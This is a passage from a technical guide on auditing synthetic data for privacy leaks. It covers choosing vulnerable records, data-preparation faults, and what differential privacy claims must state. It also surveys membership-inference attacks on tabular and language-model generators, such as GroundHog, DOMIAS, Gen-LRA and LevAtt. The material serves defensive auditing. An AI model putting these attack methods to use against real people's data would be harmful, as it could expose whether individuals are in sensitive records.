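| At random | 0.732 | 0.535 | 0.613 | 0.618 |
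| One rare or extreme value | 0.802 | 0.644 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Least likely combination, treating columns as independent | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.742 | 0.787 |
| Distance to five nearest neighbours | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.810 |

The distance rule beat random choice by 0.21 on average. With BayNet and the UK census, an auditor who tested ten random people would have concluded that the attack barely worked, even though it worked well on the most isolated records.

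Selecting records by distance still misses many people at risk. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) reports a test of all 1,000 records in one set-up, using BayNet and the US census data. The attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 on 54 records and at least 0.6 on 200. The 100 records with the highest distance scores were more likely to be vulnerable than randomly chosen ones, but a significant proportion of the vulnerable records lay outside that group.

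Who counts as "unusual" also depends on the definition. Sun and colleagues tested synthetic hospital discharge summaries from a generator without differential privacy. The best attack had an AUC of 0.64 for summaries with unusual wording and 0.77 for patients with rare combinations of conditions. An auditor can guard against a poor definition by testing more than one unusual group and adding a random sample for comparison.

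An auditor can also find vulnerable records by tracking how much the model's error on each record varies during training. *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) describes this method, which requires no shadow models. It was developed for machine-learning models in general, so an auditor should check it against direct attacks on the generator. The developer has to save the errors during training, so the auditor must ask for them before training starts.

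A record's risk depends on who else is in the table, because someone who stands out in one sample may be ordinary in another. Researchers often overlook this by training generators on many different samples, with the target record added to half of them, to estimate its risk. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin and colleagues instead kept the real training set, replaced only the target record, and retrained with different random starting points. They classed a record as high-risk if the attack on it had an AUC above 0.8. The usual method missed 67 to 94 per cent of these records, depending on the generator and dataset. Keeping the training set fixed is also closer to the EDPB's comparison with and without one person's data.

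### An example: the hospital's scope statement

A hypothetical hospital has records of 10,000 patients and wants to publish a synthetic version for researchers. It first merges duplicate patient files and combines each patient's visits, so that each row represents one person. It then randomly assigns 5,000 patients to the training data and holds out the other 5,000. The random split makes the two groups comparable but leaves only half the data for training. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an attacker wrongly labels 50 held-out patients as members of the training data. An attacker guessing at random would correctly identify about 50 members at that rate.

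| Choice | The hospital's decision |
|---|---|
| Release | One synthetic table of 5,000 rows, which anyone may download. The hospital will not give access to the generator or publish scores computed from the real records. |
| Columns | Age, sex, district, month of admission, length of stay and main diagnosis. |
| Unit of protection | A patient, including all of that patient's visits. |
| Insurer | Has the synthetic table, the target's full row and similar real records. Does not know the algorithm. Wants to learn whether the target was a patient in the training data. |
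| Employer | Has the synthetic table and knows the target's age, sex, district and month of admission. Wants to learn the diagnosis. |
| Insider | Has everything the insurer has, and also knows the algorithm and its settings. |
| Records to test | All 10,000 patients with inexpensive attacks, with separate results for the 1,000 who have the highest distance scores. Shadow models for 100 members, 50 with the highest scores and 50 chosen at random. |
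| Not covered | Further synthetic tables, access to the generator, and synthetic versions of the patients' discharge summaries. |

The auditor ranks all 10,000 patients together by distance, to compare unusual members with equally unusual non-members. At the speeds Meeus and colleagues reported, shadow models for 100 patients would take 6 to 25 days of computing. The hospital's would probably take longer, because those figures come from training sets of 1,000 records.

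### Signs of a badly set scope

A scope that looks complete can still describe the wrong release. If the hospital retrained its generator on all 10,000 patients after a successful audit, 5,000 of them would not have been tested as members, and the risk to the other 5,000 could change. The same problem arises if the audit covers one file but the product lets users generate more.

The choice of non-members can also distort the results. If the training data came from 2024 and the held-out data from 2019, an attack might separate the groups by changes in treatment and appear to detect membership. An auditor can check for this by trying to tell the two groups apart without using the synthetic data, and if that works, the groups are not comparable.

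Other warning signs are easy to spot in an audit report. One is a claim that "ten vulnerable records" passed, with no rule for how the auditor chose them. Another is an assumed attacker who knows less than the actual recipients, such as an outsider with no similar data when the first recipient will be a university that runs its own patient registry. A third is an attacker who appears in the original scope statement but has no results in the final report.

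## Checks on data preparation, training and differential privacy claims

Every later test of the hypothetical hospital's release assumes that the 5,000 held-out patients had no influence on the generator. Ordinary data preparation can let their records influence it, and an auditor who arrives after training can rarely undo that influence. The auditor therefore checks the project's scripts, logs and dates before looking at any synthetic records.

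### Held-out records that influence the generator

Suppose the hospital's developers clean all 10,000 records together, fill gaps with averages from the whole table, choose which columns to keep, and only then split the patients into a training half and a held-out half. The held-out patients will have influenced the generator, so a membership test will show a smaller difference between the halves than it should, and the release will look safer than it is.

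If nobody set records aside before training, the hospital could use patients who arrived later as non-members. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) compares this to an observational study and proposes statistical corrections for differences between the groups. These corrections may make an audit of a finished release usable, but a random split still provides stronger evidence because it doesn't need them.

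The auditor should ask for the script that split the data, the list of record identifiers in each half, and a dated log entry showing that the split came first. Running the script again with the same random seed should produce the same list.

A patient who appears twice under different spellings of a name may end up in both the training half and the held-out half of the data. If an attack then flags the held-out copy as a member, it has correctly identified someone in the training data, but the tester counts a false positive. Relatives cause a milder form of the problem. A mother and son from the same village with the same inherited disease may have such similar records that training on one makes the other look like a member. *UniAud* (2025) reports that dependencies between records weaken audits that test many records in a single training run. The auditor should ask how many exact and near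 matches remain between the halves, what rule the hospital used to find them, and whether it kept members of a household together. Repeating the test without the matched pairs will show how much they affect the result.

### Value ranges and categories read from the real data

Many generators with differential privacy accept only categories, so developers first cut numerical columns into bins. The software usually sets the range of the bins from each column's lowest and highest values in the training data. If one patient stayed in hospital for 400 days and nobody else stayed longer than 90, the top bin reveals that patient's stay, however much noise the developers add later. Lists of categories cause the same problem. In the clinic from the first section, "Wilson disease" is on the list of diagnoses only because of patient 8.

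Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, tested how the source of the column ranges affects privacy, using a table of 4,898 wines. The target wine had values of 289 and 440 in two columns where no other wine exceeded 146.5 and 366.5, respectively. They trained 200 shadow models with the target and 200 without it, then ran an attack called GroundHog, which uses only summary statistics such as each column's minimum, maximum and mean. When the software read the ranges straight from the data, the attack was almost always right, even though the generators had an epsilon of 1. When the ranges came from outside the data, or from a procedure with its own differential privacy, the attack did no better than guessing in all but one configuration.

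GroundHog also failed when the target was unusual but within the range of the other wines, even with epsilon at 1,000. It seems to detect the fault in the ranges more than any weakness in the generator, so passing GroundHog after repairing the ranges shows little about the rest of the process.

Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) found in *The Importance of Being Discrete* that extracting the ranges with differential privacy cut the attack's success from 100 per cent to about 50 per cent and made the synthetic data only about 4 per cent less useful on average. Taking the ranges from a published codebook is better still, since it uses none of the privacy budget.

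For each column, the auditor should ask where the range or list of categories came from. The auditor can check the answer by deleting the record with the highest value and preparing the data again. If the top bin now ends at the next-highest value, the software is reading the range from the data.

### Repeated tuning and base models

Developers choose many settings before the final training run, but Du and Li (2025) complain in *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms* that many generators come with no details of how these settings were chosen. Developers have good reason to experiment with settings, because in *The Importance of Being Discrete* the best choice of binning method and number of bins made the data almost 30 per cent more useful, on average, than the default.

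Under differential privacy, the privacy losses from trials on the real records add up, so ten trials with an epsilon of 1 each can have a total epsilon as high as 10, although more refined accounting may give a lower total. If the developers then choose among the trials by comparing their outputs with the real table, without adding noise, the guarantee does not cover that choice. If they use the held-out records instead, those patients have influenced the release and can no longer serve as valid non-members in the audit, so the hospital would need a third group of patients for tuning.

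The auditor should ask for a log of every run, including abandoned ones, with the records and epsilon each used. A separate access log should show that nobody opened the held-out data before the audit.

When a generator is built on an existing language model, the epsilon for fine-tuning does not cover what the base model learned earlier. For example, the hospital may have fine-tuned the same model for another project two years ago, using the records of all 10,000 patients. A membership test might then find little difference between the halves, because the model had already been trained on both. The auditor needs the base model's name and version, the date when its training data end, the provider's description of those data, and a list of any earlier fine-tuning. The auditor can also test the base model directly by giving it the beginning of several held-out records and checking whether it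 completes rare details that it could produce only if it had been trained on those records.

### What a differential privacy claim must specify

If a software vendor promises that nobody can re-identify a person whose data went into its product, a buyer cannot judge that promise from the privacy parameter epsilon alone. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the example of such a promise to explain why it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025; SP 800-226), which became final on 6 March 2025. The guidelines set out the main considerations and hazards in a "differential privacy pyramid", according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted guidelines for evaluating differential privacy*.

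A differential privacy claim has to specify the unit it protects, since an epsilon of 0.5 for each hospital visit becomes 6 for a patient with twelve visits. For text, the unit is often a document, but Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that one person's details may appear in several documents.

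The claim should also specify whether the two datasets in the definition differ by adding or removing one record or by replacing one. Replacing a record is the same as removing one and adding another, so a product with an epsilon of 1 for adding or removing may have an epsilon of up to 2 for replacing. Two vendors who both advertise an epsilon of 1 may therefore offer different protection.

Delta has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) describes an algorithm called Name and Shame, which picks one record at random and publishes it. On a table of 5,000 patients, this algorithm satisfies differential privacy under replacement of one record, with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 1/5,000. The hospital should therefore insist on a delta far below 1/5,000.

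Finally, the auditor needs a list of every step that uses the real records, with the epsilon for each. The hospital's list might look like this.

| Step | Reads real records? | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Take the list of diagnoses from a public classification | No | 0 |
| Find the range for length of stay | Yes | 0.2 |
| Try four settings | Yes | 1.0 |
| Train the final generator | Yes | 1.8 |
| Delete synthetic rows that copy a patient | Yes | None stated |

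The hospital might advertise an epsilon of 3, but that total leaves out the last step, which removes synthetic records that match real patients. Somebody who notices that a common combination of values never appears could infer that a real patient has it. The hospital can claim an epsilon of 3 for the generator's unfiltered output, but it has no differential privacy guarantee for the file it plans to publish.

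### From epsilon to attack limits

If delta is zero, the definition of differential privacy limits any membership attack as follows:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

The table applies this to the hospital's 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members. The attacker may wrongly identify 0.1 per cent of the non-members, or five people, as members. Someone guessing at random would also correctly identify about five members.

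| Epsilon | Most members an attack can find | Number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 14 |
| 2 | 0.74% | 37 |
| 4 | 5.5% | 273 |
| 8 | No useful limit | – |

At an epsilon of 8, the right-hand side is 298 per cent, so the limit rules nothing out. These limits hold on average over many runs, and a delta above zero raises them slightly.

Kulynych and colleagues obtain lower limits by using more information about the procedure. A single pair of epsilon and delta fits many procedures, including some that leak much more than others, and the inequality has to allow for the worst of them. Their method uses the procedure's whole trade-off curve, f. For each false-positive rate, f gives the smallest share of members that even the best attack must miss. They prove that

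attack success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

where the baseline is the attacker's chance of success without the release. The same formula covers singling out, attribute inference and reconstruction. It holds even for an attacker who knows every record except the target's.

For a procedure that adds noise from a bell curve (Gaussian noise), the curve has a simple form, and the limit on the true-positive rate is

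Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ measures how far one person's record can shift the output relative to the noise. Suppose the hospital uses this kind of noise with an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 0.00001, which corresponds to a μ of 2. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the first inequality gives no useful limit, while the curve gives a limit of 13.8 per cent, or about 690 patients. With an epsilon of 4.38 and the same delta, μ is 1, and the limit is 8 per cent from the inequality and 1.8 per cent from the curve.

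Estimates of the privacy risk from the 2020 US census vary widely with the method of calculation. The Census Bureau's state-level release has an epsilon of 10.6. By the standard calculation, it could raise an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points. An existing method based on Rényi differential privacy, a variant of the standard definition, lowers that limit to 73 points, and Kulynych and colleagues lower it to 52. For an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, their method limits the increase to less than 0.001 points.

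That last figure depends on the baseline, and a data holder could make a release look safe by choosing too low a baseline. An employer who knows that a patient takes an unusual drug starts with far better odds than one in 10,000. Kulynych and colleagues warn about this and also give a limit that holds for every baseline, which is 52 points for the census. An auditor should report that limit beside any lower figure and ask the data holder to justify its baseline.

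The method also requires the holder to disclose more than two numbers. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) calls current reporting practice incomplete and potentially misleading, and proposes that developers report μ. For DP-SGD, the standard training method, it finds that μ reproduces the whole curve with virtually no error.

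### Testing the code

All these limits assume that the software does what the proof describes. In *What do you want from theory alone?*, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024) tested this assumption on six implementations of three generators: PrivBayes (which uses a Bayesian network), MST (which reproduces noisy counts for selected columns and pairs of columns) and DPWGAN (a generative adversarial network).

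For each test they chose two datasets that differed in one record, trained thousands of models on them, and ran an attack that guessed which dataset each model came from. They then calculated the smallest epsilon consistent with the attack's errors:

measured ε = max{ln[(1 − α − δ)/β], ln[(1 − β − δ)/α], 0}

Here α and β are upper confidence limits on the false-positive and false-negative rates. If both are 10 per cent and delta is negligible, the measured epsilon is 2.2. That disproves a claimed epsilon of 1. It is compatible with a claimed epsilon of 4 but does not confirm it, because a better attack might make fewer errors.

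The measured epsilon depended heavily on the attack. On one version of MST with a claimed epsilon of 4, an attack on the synthetic data alone measured 0.00, while an attack on the model's internal counts measured 3.10. For DPWGAN, the researchers came close to the claimed value only by interfering with training. They also needed artificial datasets, some with just three columns and two records besides the target.

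They found several faults.

| Fault | Where | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software read ranges or categories from the data | Four of the six implementations | Attacks on the synthetic data alone had an AUC of at least 0.95 |
| Software used the same random seed each time | DPWGAN in the Synthcity library | The "random" noise was predictable |
| The length of training depended on the exact number of records | DPWGAN from a NIST competition | Epsilon of 35.8, against a claimed 0.1 |
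| Software added too little noise | An old version of PrivBayes in the DataSynthesizer library | Epsilon of 2.03, against a claimed 1 |

Experts had reviewed the competition entry and found no violation. The fault appeared only when the researchers set epsilon below 0.7 and used a batch size (the number of records the model processes at a time) of 1. An auditor therefore needs the exact version and settings that the data holder used.

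The number of trials limits how large an epsilon the method can prove. The audit measured the noise fault accurately at claimed epsilons of 1 and 2 but missed it at 10. Training the 10,000 models for one audit took between 35 minutes and about 14 hours on a 32-core server, which is practical for generators of this kind but not for a large language model.

A badly designed test can also produce a measured value of zero. Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, re-examined both generators at an epsilon of 1, where earlier audits had measured zero. They traced those results to an unstable method of choosing the attack's decision threshold. With a better method, they measured a μ of 0.43, close to the theoretical limit of 0.45. Their main test used a simplified version of the generators that counts each column separately, so it doesn't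 show whether the full software matches its privacy proof as closely.

PATE-GAN did much worse. It divides the real data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" network on each. The teachers vote on whether artificial records look real, and the generator learns only from those votes after the software adds noise to them. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined six public implementations, three of them from members of the team that invented the method. All six leaked more than their claimed epsilon of 1 allows, even on an ordinary medical dataset and when the attacker had access only to the synthetic data.

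The researchers found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs. Two implementations used a single network with access to every record instead of multiple teachers. In another, an indexing mistake gave every teacher the same part of the data. One programmer typed Python's "exclusive or" symbol where the formula needed a power. The original code also copied the exact proportions of each outcome from the real data. Its synthetic data fell about 3 per cent short of the published performance with these proportions and about 25 per cent short without them, so much of the apparent quality depended on a leak that the privacy guarantee did not account for.

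Reading the code line by line may not be enough. The SmartNoise library's version of PATE-GAN leaked heavily even though its only identified fault was an accounting error that overstated epsilon. The researchers suspect a weakness in PATE-GAN's privacy analysis itself. They reported the bugs to the developers in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any. The auditor should look up known faults in the holder's version and ask for test results from that version instead of relying on the algorithm's reputation.

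### Auditing in one training run

Training thousands of models is infeasible for many large generators. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) showed in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* how to obtain a valid lower bound on epsilon by training only one model. The auditor chooses a set of records, which may be real or canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every record, guesses that the highest-scoring records were included and the lowest-scoring ones were excluded, and makes no guess about the rest.

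If delta is zero, the probability that a guess is right is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and 80 are correct. The best estimate of epsilon is ln(80/20), or about 1.4. Allowing for chance, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that epsilon is at least 0.96, and can therefore reject a claim that it is 0.5.

Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier with a claimed epsilon of 4. They had access to the model's parameters throughout training and measured an epsilon of at least 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5 per cent. The hospital's random split could replace the canaries if the statistics allow for the fixed size of each half.

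Keinan and colleagues identify three kinds of leak that the method can miss. An algorithm may expose only a few people, as Name and Shame does, and the many uninformative guesses about everyone else hide the leak. It may leak badly but rarely, so that a single run probably looks harmless. Or it may mix records so thoroughly that nobody can isolate one person's effect without knowing the other records. The first kind is the most serious gap for an audit under the EDPB's draft, because one exposed person can be enough to make a dataset personal data.

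Researchers are still working out where auditing in one run applies. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) derives conditions under which such an audit is feasible, and *Detectability without Interference* (2026) is about designing better canaries. In 2024, Annamalai and colleagues thought it unclear how to apply the method to generative models. An audit in one run can give good evidence against a privacy claim if its result is high, but a low result does little to support the claim.

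### Whether a large epsilon still protects people

Developers often choose an epsilon between 5 and 10 because smaller values make the data less useful. Kulynych and his colleague Jean Louis Raisaro defend such values in *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, a June 2026 interview for SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data. They attribute much of the apparent danger to poor conversion formulas. In one setting with Gaussian noise, their method lowers the estimate of maximum risk from the standard method's 99 per cent to 26 per cent. They also say that in practice even an epsilon of 100 often limits attacks well. The wine experiment fits this view, since GroundHog still failed when the ranges were extracted with an epsilon of 100.

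The evidence from attacks is weaker than the evidence from the formulas. GroundHog detects little besides faulty ranges, and the audit of MST showed that one attack can find no leakage where another finds most of what the guarantee allows. Annamalai and colleagues measured an epsilon of 8.31 for DPWGAN at a claimed epsilon of 10, so the permitted leakage was not only theoretical. A defender of large epsilon values can reply that this attacker manipulated the training process and chose the dataset, which no recipient of a synthetic table could do.

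The improved formulas are convincing, but even the reduced limit they give may still be too high. In the Gaussian example with an epsilon of 10, the best possible attack would identify about 690 of the hospital's patients while wrongly accusing five people, so more than 99 per cent of its accusations would be correct. With an epsilon of 1 and no delta, it could identify at most 14 patients while wrongly accusing five people, so about a quarter of its accusations would be wrong. The larger epsilon still rules out an attack that finds everyone, but it is not enough to show that each patient's chance of identification is insignificant. The hospital would have to make that case by testing what realistic attackers can do with the release.

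## Testing tables for membership inference

In a membership test, the auditor attacks the synthetic table as an outsider would, guessing which of the hospital's 10,000 patients were in the training data. The auditor then checks these guesses against the hospital's list of who was, which a real attacker would not have.

### The test in order

1. Draw equal numbers of members and held-out non-members at random. Set aside other held-out patients to serve as the attacker's own similar records.
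2. Score every test patient against the synthetic table, using only the knowledge that the scope statement gives the attacker.
3. On a separate group of patients, choose the attack's settings and its threshold, which is the score above which it accuses someone of being a member.
4. Apply that threshold to the test patients and count the correct and false accusations.
5. Repeat with patients in different roles, with fresh synthetic tables and with retrained generators.

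In one round at the hospital, the insurer's similar records come from 3,000 held-out patients. The auditor sets the threshold using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, then tests another 1,000 of each. The patients' roles rotate between rounds, so all 10,000 have been tested after five rounds.

The threshold should be chosen on patients outside the test set, because if an auditor tries a dozen settings on the test patients and reports the best result, that result is partly due to luck. A real outsider has no list of members to learn from, so *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) offers two versions of an attack based on the distance between a record and its nearest synthetic neighbour. One version learns from the true training data, and the other uses similar records without membership labels. A data holder can run both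 to see how much of the measured risk depends on knowledge an outsider would lack.

Each kind of repetition shows a different source of chance variation. Reshuffling the test patients shows how much the result depended on who was tested, and drawing a new table from the same generator shows how much it depended on that one draw. Retraining shows whether the leak comes from the method or from a single training run. The hospital will publish only one table, so the result for that table matters most, and the auditor can use the other runs to judge how far to trust it.

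### Shadow models

*Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020) measured how often an attacker could trace synthetic data back to a particular person's record. The GroundHog attack in the previous section is named after this paper.

The attacker knows the training algorithm and has a reference dataset from the same population. For each target, the attacker draws several training sets from the reference data, trains a generator on each and labels the resulting synthetic tables "without". The attacker then adds the target to the same training sets, trains again and labels the new tables "with". A whole table is too complicated to compare directly, so the attacker reduces each one to a list of features, such as column averages, counts of each value or correlations between columns. A classifier trained on these features then predicts whether the target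 was in the training data for the published table.

Stadler and colleagues measured success as the attacker's advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

An attacker who has the real table can look the target up, which gives an advantage of 1. The privacy gain from publishing synthetic data instead is 1 minus the attacker's advantage with the synthetic table. A gain of 1 means the attacker learned nothing about the target's membership, and a gain of 0 means the synthetic table exposed it as fully as the real one.

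"Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day" tested attacks on three generators without formal privacy protection, each trained on 1,000 records from a census dataset or a Texas hospital dataset. Five randomly chosen targets in each dataset had privacy gains close to 1, meaning the attacker did little better than guessing. Five outliers, chosen for rare or extreme values, were much less protected. When the attack used the simplest features, four of the five Texas outliers had average gains below 0.8 under all three generators. One had a gain below 0.005 under CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, so the attacker could tell almost every time whether that person was in the data.

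The researchers also tested software described as differentially private with an epsilon of 0.1, which should guarantee a gain of at least 0.89. Two of the Texas outliers had gains below 0.1, because the programs read ranges and categories from the real data. When the researchers supplied the ranges and categories from an outside source, most of the outliers had the guaranteed protection.

TAPAS, an open-source toolbox that Houssiau and colleagues released in 2022, lets auditors run GroundHog and several simpler attacks. The auditor has to supply the generator and its training settings, so the toolbox suits a data holder auditing its own release. The main obstacle is the number of generators the auditor has to train. Training 20 without any target and another 20 for each of the hospital's 100 shadow-model targets would require 2,020 generators.

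### Density ratios

An attacker who doesn't know the generator can compare the synthetic table with real records from the same population. DOMIAS, an attack that van Breugel and colleagues published in 2023, gives a record x the score

DOMIAS(x) = p_S(x) / p_R(x)

Here p_S(x) is the density of synthetic records around x, and p_R(x) is the density of the attacker's reference records there. One way to estimate a density is kernel density estimation, which places a small, smooth bump on every record and adds up the bumps' heights at x.

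Suppose that 6 per cent of the hospital's synthetic patients and 5.8 per cent of the reference patients resemble a woman of 70 with heart failure. Her score is 6 divided by 5.8, or 1.03. A man of 25 with the same diagnosis resembles only 0.3 per cent of the synthetic patients and 0.1 per cent of the reference patients, so his score is 3. An attacker who used p_S alone would suspect the woman first. Dividing by the reference share corrects for how common each kind of patient is in the population.

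### Local likelihood

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, argue that DOMIAS tests the wrong hypothesis. A high ratio shows that the generator produces unusually many records near the target, but not that it does so because it was trained on the target's record. Their attack, Gen-LRA, measures how much adding the target to the reference data improves its fit to the nearby synthetic records.

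The attacker estimates a density from the reference records R, adds the target x and estimates it again. The attacker then finds the k synthetic records closest to x and adds up the change for each of them:

Gen-LRA(x) = Σ [log p_R+x(s) − log p_R(s)], summed over those k synthetic records s

Suppose that k is 3 and that adding the 25-year-old man raises the density at his three nearest synthetic records by 50, 25 and 5 per cent. His score is 0.41 + 0.22 + 0.05, or 0.68. Adding the 70-year-old woman would change the density very little, because the reference data already contain many patients like her. A synthetic record therefore adds most to the score when it lies close to the target in a region where the population has few people.

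Ward and colleagues tested Gen-LRA on artificial data, where they controlled the leak by making half of the synthetic records from training records with added noise. When the noise was slight, a simple distance attack and DOMIAS did about as well as Gen-LRA with k set to 1, with AUCs of about 0.69. With moderate noise, the distance attack and DOMIAS stopped working, but Gen-LRA with k set to 10 still worked because it pooled evidence from several imperfect copies. No attack worked with heavy noise. The best attack depends on how closely a generator copies its training records, which an auditor rarely knows in advance.

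On 1,525 synthetic tables from 35 real datasets and nine generators, Gen-LRA had the highest AUC 38.6 per cent of the time, and no rival exceeded 16 per cent. At least one rival did better than Gen-LRA on roughly 60 per cent of the tables. Average leakage was modest even over the 100 strongest runs for each measure, where Gen-LRA had a mean AUC of 0.589 and found 5.1 per cent of members before making a false accusation, compared with 0.546 and 2.4 per cent for DOMIAS.

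Ward and colleagues note that an auditor, who knows the true members, can try many values of k with little extra work and report the strongest result. To keep luck from inflating that result, the auditor has to choose k on the same patients used to set the threshold.

### Attacks built for one type of generator

Marginal-based generators, such as MST, produce rows that match selected marginals, which are counts of the values in a column or combination of columns. Suppose the hospital's generator copies the joint counts of district and diagnosis. An attacker who knows this can compare how often the target's district and diagnosis occur together in the synthetic table and in the reference data, and ignore column combinations that the generator never counted. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward and colleagues cite work by Golob and colleagues (2024) on marginal-based methods as evidence that disclosing the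 generator can substantially increase leakage, even with differential privacy.

Membership can also leak through statistics that the generator does not copy. Stadler and colleagues attacked a generator that copies each column separately and ignores how columns vary together. On the census data, the least protected outlier had a privacy gain of 0.64 against an attack using simple summary statistics. Against an attack using correlations between columns, the lowest gain was below 0.32, for a different outlier.

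Diffusion models give attackers another opening because they learn to remove noise from records and tend to do so more accurately for the records they trained on. An attacker with access to the model can add noise to a target's record and measure how well the model removes it. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest to attack such models. The organisers trained the models on samples of 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank and supplied 30 shadow models of each type, with the members marked. They ranked entries by the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, at which random guessing would find 10 per cent of members.

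| What the attacker could see | Best result, single table | Best result, linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |
| Synthetic data and the model | 46% | 35% |

One team won all four tracks of the MIDST Challenge. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (2025) reports that attacks designed for image generators did not work on tables, and that success depended heavily on which noise the attacker added. The team therefore measured the model's errors across many noise samples and stages of noise removal, and trained a classifier on those errors. In the track with linked tables and access to the model, no other entry did significantly better than guessing, so a data holder who had relied on any other team might have concluded that the model was safe.

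Even the contestants who saw only synthetic data knew the type of generator and had shadow models for it, so they resembled the hospital's insider more than its insurer. Most entries attacked a model called TabDDPM, and Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether another model, TabSyn, is safer or has just received less attention. The contest also tested individual transactions, even in the tracks with linked tables, so its results do not show how easily someone could identify a customer from all of that customer's rows. Ward found leaks in that case that single-table attacks missed.

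Language models leak in yet another way, because they write numbers one piece at a time. Suppose a hospital bill is 48,213.67 and a synthetic row contains 98,213.67. The amounts differ by 50,000, so an ordinary distance attack sees no resemblance, yet all but one of the digits are the same. LevAtt, the attack in *When Tables Leak*, turns each row into a string of characters and counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would change one string into another. This count is the Levenshtein distance, ℓ. The score is

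LevAtt(x) = −min ℓ(x, s), taken over all synthetic rows s

LevAtt, an attack that compares rows as strings of digits, needs only the synthetic table. In tests on 35 datasets, three models each received 32, 64 or 128 real rows in their prompts and had to generate the same number of new rows. GPT-4o-mini leaked relatively little, but Llama 3.3 and TabPFN-v2, a model built for tables, leaked heavily on some datasets. When TabPFN-v2 received 128 real rows of baseball statistics, LevAtt could use the synthetic rows to tell all 128 apart from held-out real rows. Attacks that treated the values as ordinary numbers and categories missed the leak. An auditor of a language-model generator who omits a test on digit strings could therefore miss a leak even when it exposes every real row in the prompt.

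### What two large comparisons found

Synth-MIA is a software library with 13 attacks that need no knowledge of the generator. Ward and colleagues used it on 48 datasets and nine generators, with five training runs for each combination. They trained the generators on 80 per cent of each dataset, used half of the rest as non-members in the test, and gave the other half to the attacker as reference records. For each synthetic table, they reported the result of the most successful attack. The table shows the averages for six of the generators.

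| Generator | AUC | Members found with no false positives | Members found at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealTabFormer (language model) | 0.594 | 5.3% | 22.4% |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 0.569 | 4.3% | 18.6% |
| TVAE (variational autoencoder) | 0.551 | 3.0% | 16.6% |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 0.548 | 2.7% | 15.6% |
| CTGAN (adversarial network) | 0.544 | 2.8% | 15.4% |
| PATE-GAN, epsilon of 1 | 0.536 | 2.7% | 14.8% |

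Generators that produced more faithful data generally leaked more, and so did those trained on smaller datasets. Making the synthetic table two or three times as large had only a slight effect. Every attack was the best choice on at least some tables, which is a good reason to run many, and an audit with the whole library took only about three minutes per table on average.

The absolute figures are harder to interpret, because the best of 13 results tends to look good even when no attack works. In a dataset of 1,000 rows, this design leaves 800 members and 100 non-members to test. An attack that scored rows at random would find about 1 per cent of the members, on average, before its first false positive. The best of 13 unrelated random attacks would find about 3 per cent, and the highest of their AUCs would average about 0.55. The real attacks overlap and many of the datasets are larger,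 so luck inflates the benchmark's figures by less than this. Much of the apparent leakage at the bottom of the table could still be luck, but RealTabFormer's lead is harder to attribute to it.

The same caution applies to the ten datasets on which PATE-GAN leaked most, because Ward and colleagues picked them out after seeing the results. With an epsilon of 1, the best attacks on these datasets found an average of 19 per cent of members without a false positive. A correct implementation could not allow this if the true false-positive rate were zero and delta were negligible. Earlier audits found faults in every public version of PATE-GAN they examined, so a real leak is still plausible.

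Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data*, reached a more reassuring conclusion using fewer attacks. They tested four generators on three datasets of between 1,000 and about 27,000 records, and repeated the process on 30 random splits of each. Their attacks used the distance to the nearest synthetic record, the density of synthetic records, the number of synthetic records nearby (the "Monte Carlo" attack), and DOMIAS. For DOMIAS, they gave the attacker a tenth of the training data as reference records, as if some of the private table had already leaked. Increasing this share to as much as 30 per cent made little difference.

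Attacks on Mixup, which blends pairs of real records, reached an AUC of about 0.8 on the smallest dataset. No attack reached 0.6 against TVAE, CTGAN or CTAB-GAN+, and the plain distance attack was usually the most effective. Fantino and colleagues recommend CTGAN and CTAB-GAN+ as candidates for sensitive data, and argue that differential privacy would probably make the synthetic data less useful without meaningfully improving privacy.

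The evidence does not support that last step. Fantino and colleagues ran no shadow models because of the computation required, and they measured attack success only by AUC. Stadler and colleagues had found that CTGAN gave one hospital patient almost no protection. Both findings can be true because an attack can fail on nearly everyone and still succeed against a few people.

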